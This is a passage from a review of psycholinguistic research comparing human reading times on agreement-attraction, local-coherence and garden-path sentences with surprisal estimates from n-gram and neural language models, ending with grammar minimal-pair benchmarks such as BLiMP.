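More recent German studies suggest that the local analysis is brief. In *The time course of local coherence effects in German*, Schoknecht, Paape and Vasishth (2025) measured self-paced reading and brain activity. As soon as people read the local clause, they slowed down and showed a larger P600, a brain response that researchers associate with reanalysing a sentence, but the difficulty did not persist. In the eye-tracking study *Does Local Coherence Lead to Targeted Regressions and Illusions of Grammaticality?*,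 Paape, Vasishth and Engbert (2021) also found an immediate effect, but no sign that a local clause made people accept an ungrammatical sentence.

*Do local coherence effects exist in English reduced relative clauses?* (Paape, Smith and Vasishth, 2024) re-examines the original English finding. The German results don't depend on that construction, which many English speakers barely accept.

### Agreement attraction in reading

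Agreement attraction is the better-known case of nearby words competing with structure. Ronald Reagan once said that *the sheer weight of all these figures make them harder to understand*, using the plural verb *make* with the singular subject *weight*. *Agreement attraction in comprehension* (Wagers, Lau and Phillips, 2009) reports that speakers asked to continue beginnings like *The key to the cabinets* use a plural verb about 13% of the time. After beginnings like *The keys to the cabinet*, they wrongly use a singular verb only about 3% of the time.

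That imbalance is a problem for an account based on word pairs, because *cabinet* should prompt *is* about as strongly as *cabinets* prompts *are*. Wagers and colleagues describe other findings that also count against such an account. In *The inscription on the door of the toilets*, the middle noun causes more errors than the last one, even though the last one is next to the verb. Speakers also make attraction errors in questions such as *Are the helicopter for the flights safe?*, where the verb comes before both nouns.

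For reading, Wagers and colleagues found a sentence type in which the word before the verb never changes:

1. *The musician who the reviewer praises so highly will …*
2. *The musicians who the reviewer praises so highly will …*
3. \**The musician who the reviewer praise so highly will …*
4. \**The musicians who the reviewer praise so highly will …*

In all four sentences, the subject of *praise* is *reviewer*, which is also the word just before the verb. A bigram model predicts the verb from that word alone, so it must treat *musician* and *musicians* alike. Readers, however, were less likely to notice an incorrect verb after *musicians*, even though that noun came four words before the verb. With *musician*, they spent 337 milliseconds on the word after a correct verb and 399 after an incorrect one, a difference of 62. With *musicians*, the times were 331 and 341, and the difference of 10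 was not significant.

It had no such effect on correct sentences, where the times with *musician* and *musicians* were 337 and 331. Wagers and colleagues call this a grammatical asymmetry. They also report it for sentences like *The key to the cabinets*, in which a plural noun makes the wrong verb *are* easier to read but doesn't make the right verb *is* harder. Some earlier studies had found *is* harder to read after a plural noun. Wagers and colleagues reply that plural nouns take longer to process, and that the delay can spill over onto the verb. In another of their experiments, in sentences with no attractor, the word after *keys* took 480 milliseconds to read and the word after *key* took 417.

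A third experiment, which analyzed data from 56 readers, used the *musician* sentences again. This time the plural noun reduced the disruption but did not remove it. When the subject was plural, as in *The musician who the reviewers praises*, the singular *musician* did not make the error less disruptive, which matches the imbalance in speech.

### Word pairs or a search of memory?

The memory account, in which a verb makes readers search memory for its subject, can explain why readers sometimes miss an agreement error but rarely see one in a correct sentence. In *The key to the cabinets are*, the verb needs a plural subject, but *key* is singular and *cabinets* isn't the subject. Both nouns match partly, so the search sometimes returns *cabinets* and the reader misses the error. In *The key to the cabinets is*, *key* matches fully, so the search returns it. *Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement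 Attraction Rarely Leads to Misinterpretation* (Schlueter, Parker and Lau, 2019) describes a variant in which readers predict the verb's number and search memory only if the verb doesn't match, so a correct verb triggers no search.

Alternatively, readers may store the subject with the wrong number before they reach the verb. In one version of this idea, the plural feature of *cabinets* passes up the syntax tree to the whole phrase. The table compares what the three accounts predict when the other noun changes from singular to plural.

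| Sentence | Word pairs | Subject stored wrongly | Memory search | Found by Wagers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \**The key to the cabinets are* | easier | easier | easier | easier |
| *The key to the cabinets is* | harder | harder | little change | little change |
| \**The musicians who the reviewer praise* | no change | weak effect at most | easier | easier |
| *The musicians who the reviewer praises* | no change | weak effect at most | little change | no change |

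The *musicians* sentences are strong evidence that word pairs are not the cause of attraction. They don't rule out every n-gram model, because *musicians* falls just inside the window of a five-gram model.

The asymmetry is weaker evidence against a wrongly stored subject than it seems. Suppose that a reader of *The key to the cabinets* gives a 10% chance to the subject having been *keys*. Take the invented full-context probabilities from the first section and swap them for a singular subject, so that *is* has a probability of 0.10 and *are* 0.005. The doubt about the subject changes them to

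P(*are*) = 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.0145

P(*is*) = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0905

The surprisal of the wrong verb falls by 1.5 bits, while that of the right verb rises by only 0.14 bits. If difficulty depends on surprisal, even a symmetrical memory error makes wrong verbs much easier to read and right verbs hardly any harder. However, at 4 milliseconds per bit, the 1.5-bit drop amounts to only 6 milliseconds, while *musicians* reduced the disruption by about 50 milliseconds. This account would also need a reason why a plural *musicians* makes readers misremember *reviewer*.

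Similar mistakes occur across sentences. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, describe experiments with short Dutch stories in which, for example, Megan eats a pear but not an apple, and the next morning eats an apple *again*. The story is incoherent, but the earlier mention of an apple can make the last part easier to read, even though she did not eat it. The studies attribute this effect, too, to a faulty memory search, though repeating the word *apple* may also help.

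### A missing verb

*The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died* needs three verbs, one for each animal. Without *bit*, it becomes *The mouse that the cat that the dog chased died*, which is ungrammatical because the cat has no verb. Many English readers nevertheless find such sentences no worse than the complete ones. Vasishth and colleagues (2010) found that English speakers read the end of these sentences faster when the middle verb was missing, while German speakers reading German slowed down.

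Limited memory could explain the English result. A reader who has to remember three unfinished clauses may forget one, and then two verbs seem enough. But limited memory should produce the same illusion in German. Frank, Trompenaars and Vasishth (2016) found that Dutch speakers don't show the illusion in Dutch, while both Dutch and German speakers show it when they read English. They proposed that the statistics of each language cause this difference. Dutch and German relative clauses put their verbs at the end, so readers of these languages often see several verbs in a row, whereas English readers rarely do. A recurrent network trained on both Dutch and English reproduced the difference.

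This is good evidence that experience with a language matters, but weaker evidence that memory doesn't, since reading in a second language may tax memory. Häussler and Bader (2015) also found the illusion in some German sentences, so the contrast between the languages is not absolute. The network also doesn't show that short strings are responsible, because it could use all the preceding words. A model given only the last two word classes might learn that a third verb is rare in English, but it could not track how many subjects still needed a verb.

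### Local parsing or doubt about earlier words

Standard surprisal theory has trouble explaining local coherence effects. *Correcting the Incorrect*, a paper on modelling these effects, points out that a structure ruled out by the earlier words appears to influence how hard the next word is to process, even though the theory gives that structure a probability of zero and so predicts no influence.

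Tabor and colleagues favour self-organised parsing, in which each word comes with a small piece of syntax tree with open slots, and the pieces compete to join up. *The player* and *tossed* can form a bond even though *the player* is already the object of *smiled at*, and the reader slows down until the stronger structure wins. They also consider a parser with a preliminary stage that processes only a few words at a time, such as an n-gram model that labels each word with its part of speech. If that stage labels *tossed* as a past-tense verb, the main parser has to correct it. A tagger that uses only the previous word's label would not distinguish *prisoner transported* from *gold transported*, since both nouns have the same label, so explaining the second experiment requires a stage that uses more information about the words.

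Levy proposed in 2008 that readers may instead use the whole sentence correctly but be unsure what its earlier words were. This is a noisy-channel account, which treats the words as a message that may have become garbled on its way to the reader. A small slip turns *The coach smiled at the player* into *The coach smiled as the player*, after which *tossed* is an ordinary verb. Suppose the reader starts with a 2% suspicion that the word was *as*, and that *tossed* is 50 times as likely after *as the player* as after *at the player*. Bayes' rule then gives

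P(*as* | *tossed*) = (0.02 × 50) ÷ (0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.51

One word has raised the suspicion from 2% to 51%, and on this account that large change of mind slows the reader down. *Thrown* would not raise the suspicion, because it doesn't fit after *as the player*.

If readers have difficulty because they are uncertain about earlier words, replacing *at* with *toward*, which looks nothing like *as*, should remove the difficulty. Levy and three colleagues reported in 2009 that it did, but a later replication with 72 readers and 56 sentences found evidence against the effect. Schoknecht and colleagues also conclude that their German results don't support this explanation, and Paape and colleagues found only weak signs that readers look back at words they have reason to doubt. The evidence so far favours some form of local parsing instead.

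A related proposal assumes that the reader is certain of the earlier words but interprets a short string on its own before applying the context. By itself, *the player tossed* is almost always a clause, so the context forces a large correction, which takes time. *The player thrown* already looks like a noun with a relative clause, so it needs little correction. The size of the correction is measured by relative entropy, which Levy also used to derive surprisal, but here the starting point is a belief based on the local string alone. This describes a local parser in terms of probability, so the local-parsing and probabilistic approaches are closer than they seem. Hancock and Tabor (2021) argue in *Interaction between local coherence and garden path effects supports a nonlinear dynamical model of sentence processing* that self-organised, noisy-channel and surprisal models can still be distinguished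 when a local clause follows an earlier ambiguity.

### Lossy-context surprisal

In the theory of lossy-context surprisal, which Futrell, Gibson and Levy set out in 2020, the reader predicts the next word from a memory state, *r*, in which some of the context may be missing or wrong:

difficulty of a word = average over *r* of −log₂ P(word | *r*)

P(word | *r*) = sum over contexts *c* of P(*c* | *r*) × P(word | *c*)

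The second line describes how a reader uses what is left in memory to work out how likely each possible context is, then averages the predictions that follow from each. The reader relies on knowledge of the language here, because common beginnings are better guesses than rare ones. An English reader who has lost part of *The mouse that the cat that the dog* will probably reconstruct a version with one clause fewer and expect only two verbs. In German, where every relative clause ends with its verb, the correct reconstruction is more likely. The theory explains the missing-verb illusion by combining memory and language statistics.

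In models that predict reading difficulty from imperfect memory, the modeller decides how memory loses information and can choose a pattern that suits the data. Hahn and colleagues reduced this freedom in 2022. In their model, a reader can keep only a limited number of words and learns to keep those that most improve prediction. The model predicts that readers are more likely to lose *that* in *The report that the doctor annoyed the patient was …* than in a sentence beginning *The fact that*. Because *that* follows *fact* so often, readers can restore it if they forget it. The last verb, *was*, should therefore be harder to read after *report*. Hahn and colleagues confirmed this in reading experiments. How often *that* follows *fact* thus affects a verb several words later, through the reader's memory of the sentence.

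### A worked conflict

The lossy-context formula can show how much a nearby noun should matter if we assume a very simple memory, in which the reader at the verb remembers either the whole beginning of the sentence or only the last word. The average surprisal is then a weighted average of full-context surprisal and bigram surprisal. Goodkind and Bicknell inferred this mixture from reading times, apart from the rescaling, with a weight of 0.39 on the bigram. The rescaling changes both *is* and *are* by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

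In the invented example, the full context favours *are* by log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, and *cabinet* alone favours *is* by log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. Weighting the two gives

0.61 × 4.32 − 0.39 × 3.58 = 1.24 bits

Now change the nearby noun to *cabinets* and reverse its bigram probabilities, so that it favours *are* by 3.58 bits. The sum becomes

0.61 × 4.32 + 0.39 × 3.58 = 4.03 bits

| Beginning | Full context | Last word | Weighted advantage of *are* |
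|---|---|---|---|
| *The keys to the cabinet* | 4.32 | −3.58 | 1.24 |
| *The keys to the cabinets* | 4.32 | 3.58 | 4.03 |

When local word statistics and sentence structure conflict, structure still prevails, by the same ratio of 2.4 to 1 as before. When they agree, the ratio is about 16 to 1. The local cue would prevail only if its weight exceeded 4.32 ÷ (4.32 + 3.58), or about 0.55. The same reader, with the same weights, can therefore seem to follow structure in one sentence and depend heavily on neighbouring words in another.

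The model correctly predicts the direction of attraction but not its pattern. Changing *cabinet* to *cabinets* lowers the surprisal of *are* by 1.4 bits and raises that of *is* by the same amount, so a matching noun should help one verb exactly as much as it hinders the other. Wagers and colleagues did not find this symmetry with singular subjects. The model also predicts as many errors after *The keys to the cabinet* as after *The key to the cabinets*, and no effect of *musicians* on *praise*. A memory that loses individual words, or confuses one noun with another, fits these results better than one that keeps either everything or only the last word. Word pairs could still contribute a little. Wagers and colleagues note that Haskell and MacDonald found small effects of a noun's distance from the verb on errors in speaking.

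## Can next-word probability account for the difficulty of misleading sentences?

An attractor like *cabinet* is a single misleading noun, whereas the whole beginning of a garden-path sentence like *The horse raced past the barn fell* is misleading. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen, 2022) gives an example of each of the three classic types of garden-path sentence, and in all three the difficulty starts at *deserved*.

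| Type | Example | What readers first assume | Addition that prevents the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb/reduced relative (MV/RR) | *The suspect sent the file deserved further investigation* | The suspect sent a file to someone | *who was* before *sent* |
| Noun phrase/sentence (NP/S) | *The suspect showed the file deserved further investigation* | The suspect showed someone the file | *that* after *showed* |
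| Noun phrase/zero (NP/Z) | *Because the suspect changed the file deserved further investigation* | The suspect changed the file | a comma after *changed* |

Each name gives the structure readers expect, then the correct one. In the first sentence, someone sent the file to the suspect. In the second, the suspect showed that the file deserved investigation. In the third, the suspect changed in some way and *the file* begins a new clause, so *changed* has "zero" objects. Researchers measure how long readers spend on *deserved* and the next word or two, with and without the addition in the last column. They call the difference in reading time the garden-path effect.

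### One stage or two

On the older, two-stage theories, readers keep only one analysis of the sentence in mind, or a few. When *deserved* doesn't fit, they have to go back and build another, and this reanalysis takes extra time. Surprisal theory has only one stage, because readers never drop an analysis that still fits. *Deserved* is hard only because the analysis that allows it had a low probability:

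P(*deserved* | misleading beginning) = P(right structure) × P(*deserved* | right structure)

In the clear version, the right structure has a probability of about 1, so the first factor has almost no effect. The extra surprisal in the misleading version is therefore −log₂ P(right structure). If, hypothetically, readers gave the right structure a probability of 1%, *deserved* would have 6.6 bits more surprisal than in the clear version.

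This account is attractive because predictability affects reading everywhere, so the theory needs no special mechanism for misleading sentences. But it also predicts a specific amount of slowing. At 4 milliseconds per bit, 6.6 bits should slow reading by about 27 milliseconds. Van Schijndel and Linzen cite an earlier experiment that found an effect of 70 milliseconds in NP/Z sentences. At the same rate, that effect would require 17.5 bits, so readers would have to give the right structure a probability of about 1 in 185,000.

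### From ordinary sentences to misleading ones

Van Schijndel and Linzen turned the theory's fixed cost per bit into a test with four steps:

1. The same people read garden-path sentences, their clear versions and some ordinary sentences, called fillers.
2. A regression on the fillers alone estimates how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds, allowing for word length, frequency, position and spillover.
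3. A language model supplies the surprisals in both versions of each garden-path sentence. Multiplying the difference by the milliseconds per bit gives the predicted slowdown.
4. The researchers compare this prediction with the slowdown they measured.

They used self-paced reading times from 224 people for NP/S and NP/Z sentences and from 73 others for MV/RR sentences. The surprisals came from two recurrent networks, one trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia and the other on soap-opera dialogue. They included the second in case Wikipedia's long sentences made unusual structures too predictable. In the fillers, each bit of surprisal added about 2 milliseconds of reading time in total, spread over several words.

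Averaged over three words, the measured effects were 15 milliseconds for NP/S, 22 for MV/RR and 28 for NP/Z. Both networks predicted a slowdown for every type, but the predicted slowdowns were all significantly too small. They also got the order wrong, predicting a slightly larger effect for NP/S than for NP/Z. Assuming more milliseconds per bit would make the predictions larger, but no single rate can reverse their order.

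The ambiguity did affect the networks' predictions. After *The soldiers warned about the dangers*, the Wikipedia network gave a high probability to a full stop, as a misled reader would, but not to the verb that came next. The networks could also produce high surprisal, since words in the filler sentences regularly exceeded 18 bits.

Arehalli and colleagues tested whether readers give more weight to structure than a language model does. A model's surprisal at a word combines how unexpected the word's grammatical role is with how unexpected the particular word is. To measure the grammatical part separately, they trained networks to predict each word's supertag as well as the word. A supertag is a detailed label for how a word combines with its neighbours, so *gathered* has different supertags in *The squirrels gathered near the tree* and *The squirrels gathered a few acorns*. A rare noun such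 as *microbes* in an ordinary position had high word surprisal but low supertag surprisal.

They then used the filler sentences to estimate a separate rate for each kind of surprisal. The predicted garden-path effects grew, but were still at most about a tenth the size of the measured effects. The networks chose the correct supertag about 84% of the time, so a better measure of structure might raise the predictions somewhat, but it is unlikely to raise them tenfold.

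### Two thousand readers

The early experiments were too small to rank the three types with confidence. *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) reports self-paced reading times from 2,000 people, each of whom read all three types. The effects were largest at the word after the disambiguating one, where MV/RR sentences slowed readers by 202 milliseconds, NP/Z by 150 and NP/S by 64.

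For MV/RR, both GPT-2 and a recurrent network predicted an effect of about 7 milliseconds. The models came closest for NP/S, but even there the measured effect was ten times the predicted one. They also predicted much the same difficulty for all three types. The effect varied a good deal among sentences of the same type, from 59 to 258 milliseconds for NP/Z, and surprisal accounted for at most about half of the explainable variation.

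The benchmark also included ungrammatical sentences, such as *Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately*. These slowed readers by 57 milliseconds, but the models predicted a slowdown of only 8. The models assigned similar surprisal to the agreement error and the MV/RR sentence, while the MV/RR sentence slowed people more than three times as much. One simple explanation is that readers reanalyze the MV/RR sentence, whereas an agreement error has no correct structure to find. Huang and colleagues suggest another, that readers attribute the error to a typo or to their own memory, as lossy-context surprisal would allow.

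Many readers apparently never recovered from the misleading sentences. After sentences like *The little girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm*, they were asked questions like *Did the girl feed the lamb?* The answer is no, but readers answered such questions correctly only 44% of the time for MV/RR sentences and 37% for NP/Z sentences. A reader who had become certain of the one structure compatible with *remained* should have had little trouble with these questions.

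### Moving on and looking back

In self-paced reading, people can't look back, and each word gets a single reading time that combines everything that happens there. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, therefore tracked the eyes of 368 people reading the same sentences. When the eyes left a word to the right, they measured the first-pass time on that word, called "forward reading time". They calculated go-past time only when the eyes went back, so it always includes rereading.

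They made their predictions from 409 sets of surprisals, which came from Transformers, recurrent networks and other kinds of language model, some saved at many stages of training. As before, they used the filler sentences to estimate how much one bit of surprisal affects reading time. The table gives averages over the three garden-path types, along with the closest prediction.

| Measure | Word | Measured increase | Closest prediction |
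|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | disambiguating word | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Forward reading time | next word | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Rate of regressions | disambiguating word | 92% | 8% |
| Rate of regressions | next word | 102% | 21% |
| Go-past time after a regression | disambiguating word | 313 ms | 29 ms |
| Go-past time after a regression | next word | 584 ms | 29 ms |

When readers continued without looking back, surprisal predicted roughly how much they slowed down. But misleading sentences also nearly doubled the rate at which readers looked back, and surprisal predicted almost none of that increase. It also failed to account for most of the rereading time that followed. Before looking back, readers spent an extra 51 milliseconds on the word, while surprisal predicted only 6.

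The same split appeared in relative clauses, where *The bus driver who the kids followed* is harder than *The bus driver who followed the kids*. At the word *the*, forward reading slowed by 17 milliseconds, and GPT-2 predicted a slowdown of 14 milliseconds. Regressions rose by 109%, but the largest predicted rise was 36%.

Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal captures routine reading, while the large slowdown arises only when a reader fails to fit the word in and has to repair the analysis. The evidence for the second claim is strong, but the match in forward reading is less certain. The 17 milliseconds could plausibly be anything from 6 to 27, and at the word after the disambiguating one in MV/RR sentences, the measured effect was three times the prediction (33 milliseconds against 11). Sorting by what the eyes did next also introduces a selection bias, because readers in the most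 trouble tend to look back. The forward group is left with the easier cases, for which a small prediction is more likely to be right. This bias can't explain why surprisal predicts so little looking back.

### Why no curve fits both kinds of sentence

All these predictions assume that each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time. Reading time may instead rise more steeply at high surprisals, in which case a rate estimated on easy sentences would be too low for hard ones. Timkey and colleagues first checked how large an effect a linear relationship could predict. They used the highest rate for go-past time that their estimates allowed, 12.4 milliseconds per bit. At the word after the disambiguating one, the low end of the measured effect was 419 milliseconds. The surprisal of that word would have to differ by about 34 bits between the two versions of the sentence to produce an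 effect that large. The highest surprisal that the model with this rate gave to any word in the test sentences was 25 bits, which corresponds to only 310 milliseconds.

They then dropped the straight line altogether. They picked out disambiguating words and filler words that had similar surprisals and came at similar points in their sentences, and compared the reading times. For words with 12 to 15 bits according to GPT-2, go-past time after a regression averaged 802 milliseconds in fillers and 1,840 in garden-path sentences. (Both figures are for the following word, where the effect of surprisal on rereading mostly shows up.)

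If reading time depended only on surprisal, words with the same surprisal would take the same time on average, whatever the shape of the curve. A curve high enough for the garden-path sentences would predict far too much rereading in the fillers, and one that fits the fillers would predict far too little in the garden-path sentences. The argument requires an increasing curve, because the words in a group differ slightly in surprisal, and those small differences could let an erratic curve fit both kinds of sentence. Word length and frequency did not explain the gap, and the other families of models gave similar results.

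But the argument assumes that GPT-2's surprisals are close to readers' own. If people find *deserved* much less likely than GPT-2 does, the words matched in the comparison may not be equally surprising to readers.

### Is the probability model wrong?

Surprisal theorists mainly reply that a better model might predict the human effects more accurately, but some obvious candidates have already failed. Models with more parameters or more training predicted smaller garden-path effects, the same inverse scaling seen in ordinary text. Timkey and colleagues also tested networks trained on syntax trees and two lossy-context models, which lose some of the preceding words. Neither approach brought the predictions noticeably closer to the human effects.

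Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested the idea that readers can hold only a few analyses of a sentence at once. If so, readers may have dropped the right analysis by the time they reach *deserved*, which should make the word extremely surprising. The researchers used networks that build trees explicitly and varied the number of analyses the networks kept from 1 to 1,000. Keeping fewer generally raised the predicted effects, but keeping just one did not, because the trees were then so poor that the verb was a bad fit even in the clear version. Even when the researchers removed by hand every analysis compatible with the right structure, so that the model was certain to be misled, the predictions were still far below the self-paced reading times of the 2,000 readers.

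A strict grammar would give *deserved* a probability of zero under the wrong structure, and so an infinite surprisal. A neural network gives every word some probability, and these networks gave the ungrammatical word too much for the theory to work. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that the missing factor is a limit on the number of analyses. It leaves open whether readers treat such a word as far less likely than any network's estimate.

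Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, built a model that comes close to accounting for this difficulty. They continued training GPT-2 on garden-path sentences, but to make its surprisals, converted to milliseconds, match people's reading times rather than to predict the text. They took the number of milliseconds per bit from words outside the disambiguating region (the point where the structure becomes clear). They tested the model on sentences it had not trained on, with different ambiguous verbs and different disambiguating words.

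| Type | Share of the human slowdown before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | 7% | 73% |
| NP/S | 19% | 83% |
| NP/Z | 15% | 73% |

These figures are for the smallest GPT-2 model. Training on one type of misleading sentence carried over to another. A model trained only on MV/RR sentences predicted an NP/S effect of 51.5 milliseconds, up from 9.6. The training also improved the fit to three collections of ordinary reading times. However, it could not produce every pattern. Many researchers attribute the difficulty of relative clauses at the verb to memory. With the same method, the best model reached only 22% of this effect in humans, and the fit to ordinary reading mostly got worse.

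So a language model's surprisals can produce effects of this size, but that does not mean the model explains them. Its probabilities come partly from the reading times they are supposed to explain, and they became worse estimates of English. On one collection of stories, perplexity rose from 53 to 80, or from 5.7 to 6.3 bits per word. Surprisal theory was appealing because readers were supposed to learn their expectations from the language around them, but nothing in that language obviously teaches them to find *deserved* so improbable. Yoshida and colleagues also recognize this problem. They worry that no result could refute the theory if researchers may train a model in any way they like, and they suggest restricting either the training or the claims about what happens in the reader's mind.

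The eye-tracking results pose a further problem for this reply. Training multiplied the predicted effects by about four to ten. If it did the same for forward reading, GPT-2's prediction of 12 milliseconds would rise to roughly 50 to 125, but people slowed by only 17. A model with surprisal values high enough to explain the rereading would therefore predict far too much slowing in forward reading, unless the rates per bit also changed. Yoshida and colleagues used only self-paced reading, which can't show whether this happens.

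### Surprisal from inside the network

Another reply is that researchers have taken the probabilities from the wrong layer of the model. A Transformer processes text in a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output becomes a prediction. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) applied the final prediction step to the earlier layers as well, to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. The study covered 21 models and 15 sets of human data.

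Early layers tended to fit fast measures best. For self-paced reading of one set of stories, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved predictions more than three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. For the same stories in the maze task, where people choose between two possible next words and so must work out how each fits, the last fifth did far better than the first. Large models had internal layers that fit human data at least as well as small models did, so inverse scaling may reflect the final layer more than large models as a whole.

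Taking probabilities from a different layer of the model doesn't do much to explain misleading sentences, and Kuribayashi and colleagues treat their result as separate from the criticism based on those sentences. Timkey and colleagues reply that an early layer might improve the predictions for forward reading, which were already fairly good, but that late layers suit the rereading measures and should behave much like the last layer. Consistent with this, *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) reports that a 2026 study by Kuribayashi and colleagues found that shallow layers better capture ordinary reading and deep layers better capture difficulty in syntactically challenging sentences. A deep layer may be the best one available and still predict much less difficulty than readers show.

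### Long subjects that don't mislead

If surprisal fell short only in garden-path sentences, reanalysis alone could explain the shortfall. A dataset from October 2026 tests sentences that don't mislead readers in this way. In *STRUCTURALCOST*, Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026) measured self-paced reading in 475 people and varied what came between a subject and its verb, as in *The violinist … leaves the stage*. They used a separate collection of stories to estimate how much reading slows per bit of surprisal. The last column gives the highest prediction from the four models that yielded a usable estimate.

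| Between *violinist* and *leaves* | Time on *leaves* | Extra time | Highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 490 ms | – | – |
| *in the large orchestra* | 512 ms | 22 ms | 1.0 ms |
| *that followed the conductor* | 539 ms | 49 ms | 0.0 ms |
| *that the conductor followed* | 583 ms | 93 ms | 2.0 ms |
| two clauses of the *that followed* kind | 504 ms | 14 ms | −0.2 ms |
| two clauses of the *that the conductor* kind | 553 ms | 63 ms | 1.7 ms |

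The predictions are again far too small, which suggests that surprisal doesn't account for all of the difficulty, though the dataset is weaker evidence about what explains the rest. Nusbaumer and colleagues attribute the difference to retrieving the subject from memory, but their data only partly fit that explanation. Nine intervening words slowed readers less than four did, whereas a memory account predicts the opposite. In *that the conductor followed leaves*, the word before *leaves* is also a verb, which readers have just had to link to its subject and object, so some of the 93 milliseconds may be spillover from that verb. The rate per bit also came from different readers and texts, which makes this a less strict test than one that uses filler sentences to estimate the rate.

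Adding surprisal from the neural models to word length and frequency improved predictions of reading times at the main verb (chi-squares from 18 to 43). Surprisal from five-gram models, whose window usually didn't include the subject, did not improve them (chi-squares below 0.1).

### What this means for transition probability

Garden-path sentences allow a stricter test of the narrow claim, without a corpus. In the examples from Arehalli and colleagues, the two words before *deserved* are *the file* in both the misleading and the clear versions. A bigram or trigram model must therefore give *deserved* the same surprisal with or without *who was*, *that* or the comma, and the same is true of *further*. However many milliseconds of reading time each bit of surprisal adds, the predicted difference at these words is zero, apart from any small spillover from earlier words. A model needs to be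 at least a four-gram to take account of *that* or the comma, and at least a five-gram to take account of *who was*.

So transition probability can't explain either the rereading or the slower forward reading. The 17-millisecond slowdown occurred during the first pass over the word, before the eyes moved elsewhere. Readers were already responding to something at least three words back, although Michaelov and Levy's argument about timing had suggested that this stage of reading would be limited to short strings. Prediction from the full context can account for roughly 17 milliseconds of the slowdown.

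## Do language models pass grammar tests by using word-to-word statistics?

A neural language model can use all the preceding words, but it could still get most verbs right from only the last word or two. Researchers test for this with minimal pairs, such as *The keys to the cabinet are numerous* and the same sentence with *is*. They usually add up the log probabilities of the words in each sentence, and the model passes if the grammatical sentence has the higher total.

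Close matching cancels out most other influences on the sentences' total probabilities, but some local ones remain. With the invented probabilities from the first section, a bigram model makes *is* 12 times as likely as *are* after *cabinet*. Suppose it also makes *numerous* 20 times as likely after *are* as after *is*. The grammatical sentence is then 20 ÷ 12, or about 1.7, times as probable as the ungrammatical one, so the bigram model passes without using *keys*. Comparing only the probabilities of *is* and *are* after the shared beginning avoids this problem.

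### From Wikipedia verbs to 101 languages

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg introduced this kind of test in 2016, using verbs from Wikipedia sentences. *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, by Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, recounts that the networks of the time did worse when the verb was far from its subject or when attractors came between them. Marvin and Linzen (2018) generated sentences from small grammars, which let them make agreement harder in controlled ways. In the same year, Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words of real sentences with other words of the same part of speech. This produced nonsense sentences like *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, so meaning could no longer help a model choose the verb.

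*BLiMP*, by Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, followed in 2020 and is the best-known test set. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, which a program generated from templates written by linguists. Warstadt and colleagues scored whole sentences but found that comparing only the critical word gave broadly similar averages.

MultiBLiMP extends the method to agreement in 101 languages, with more than 128,000 pairs. Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models and found that scores depended mainly on a model's size and on how common the language was in its training text. Further training to turn a text predictor into an assistant sometimes lowered scores.

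Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, report that GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 got about 80% of English pairs right. That is low for programs that almost always write grammatical sentences. Part of the reason may be that BLiMP's templates produce odd test sentences, such as *Sam ran around some glaciers*. Individual paid participants also chose the intended sentence only 88.6% of the time, although the majority of a group of 20 did so for 96.4% of the pairs.

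### Scores for each kind of grammar

Warstadt and colleagues tested people, GPT-2 and a 5-gram model on 12 areas of grammar. The table gives the percentage of pairs each got right, where guessing would score 50%.

| Area | Example (acceptable / unacceptable) | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | *Many girls insulted themselves / herself* | 47.9 | 99.3 | 97.5 |
| Objects of verbs | *Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark* | 71.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 |
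| Reference of pronouns | *Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself* | 64.4 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| Verbs and adjectives before *to* | *There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping* | 68.5 | 81.9 | 83.9 |
| *This*, *that*, *these*, *those* | *Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs* | 70.0 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| Omitted nouns | *one big museum and Eva passed several* / *one museum and Eva passed several big* | 36.9 | 89.3 | 85.0 |
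| Question words and gaps | *Brett knew what / that many waiters find* | 60.2 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Irregular forms | *Aaron broke / broken the unicycle* | 79.5 | 91.9 | 97.0 |
| Limits on forming questions | *Which bikes is John fixing?* / *Which is John fixing bikes?* | 57.2 | 72.7 | 84.9 |
| *Ever* and *any* | *The truck has clearly / ever tipped over* | 45.5 | 76.8 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | *No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys* | 53.5 | 79.0 | 86.6 |
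| Subject–verb agreement | *These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla* | 60.3 | 86.4 | 90.9 |
| All pairs | | 61.2 | 83.0 | 88.6 |

The 5-gram model learned from 3.1 billion tokens of news. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, learned from only 83 million tokens of Wikipedia and still scored higher, at 69.8%. The LSTM must therefore have used more than five-word strings.

Even these 12 averages hide where the 5-gram model fails. The next table shows individual sets within three of the areas.

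| Example (acceptable / unacceptable) | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The dress / dresses crumples* | 81 | 83 | 91 | 95 |
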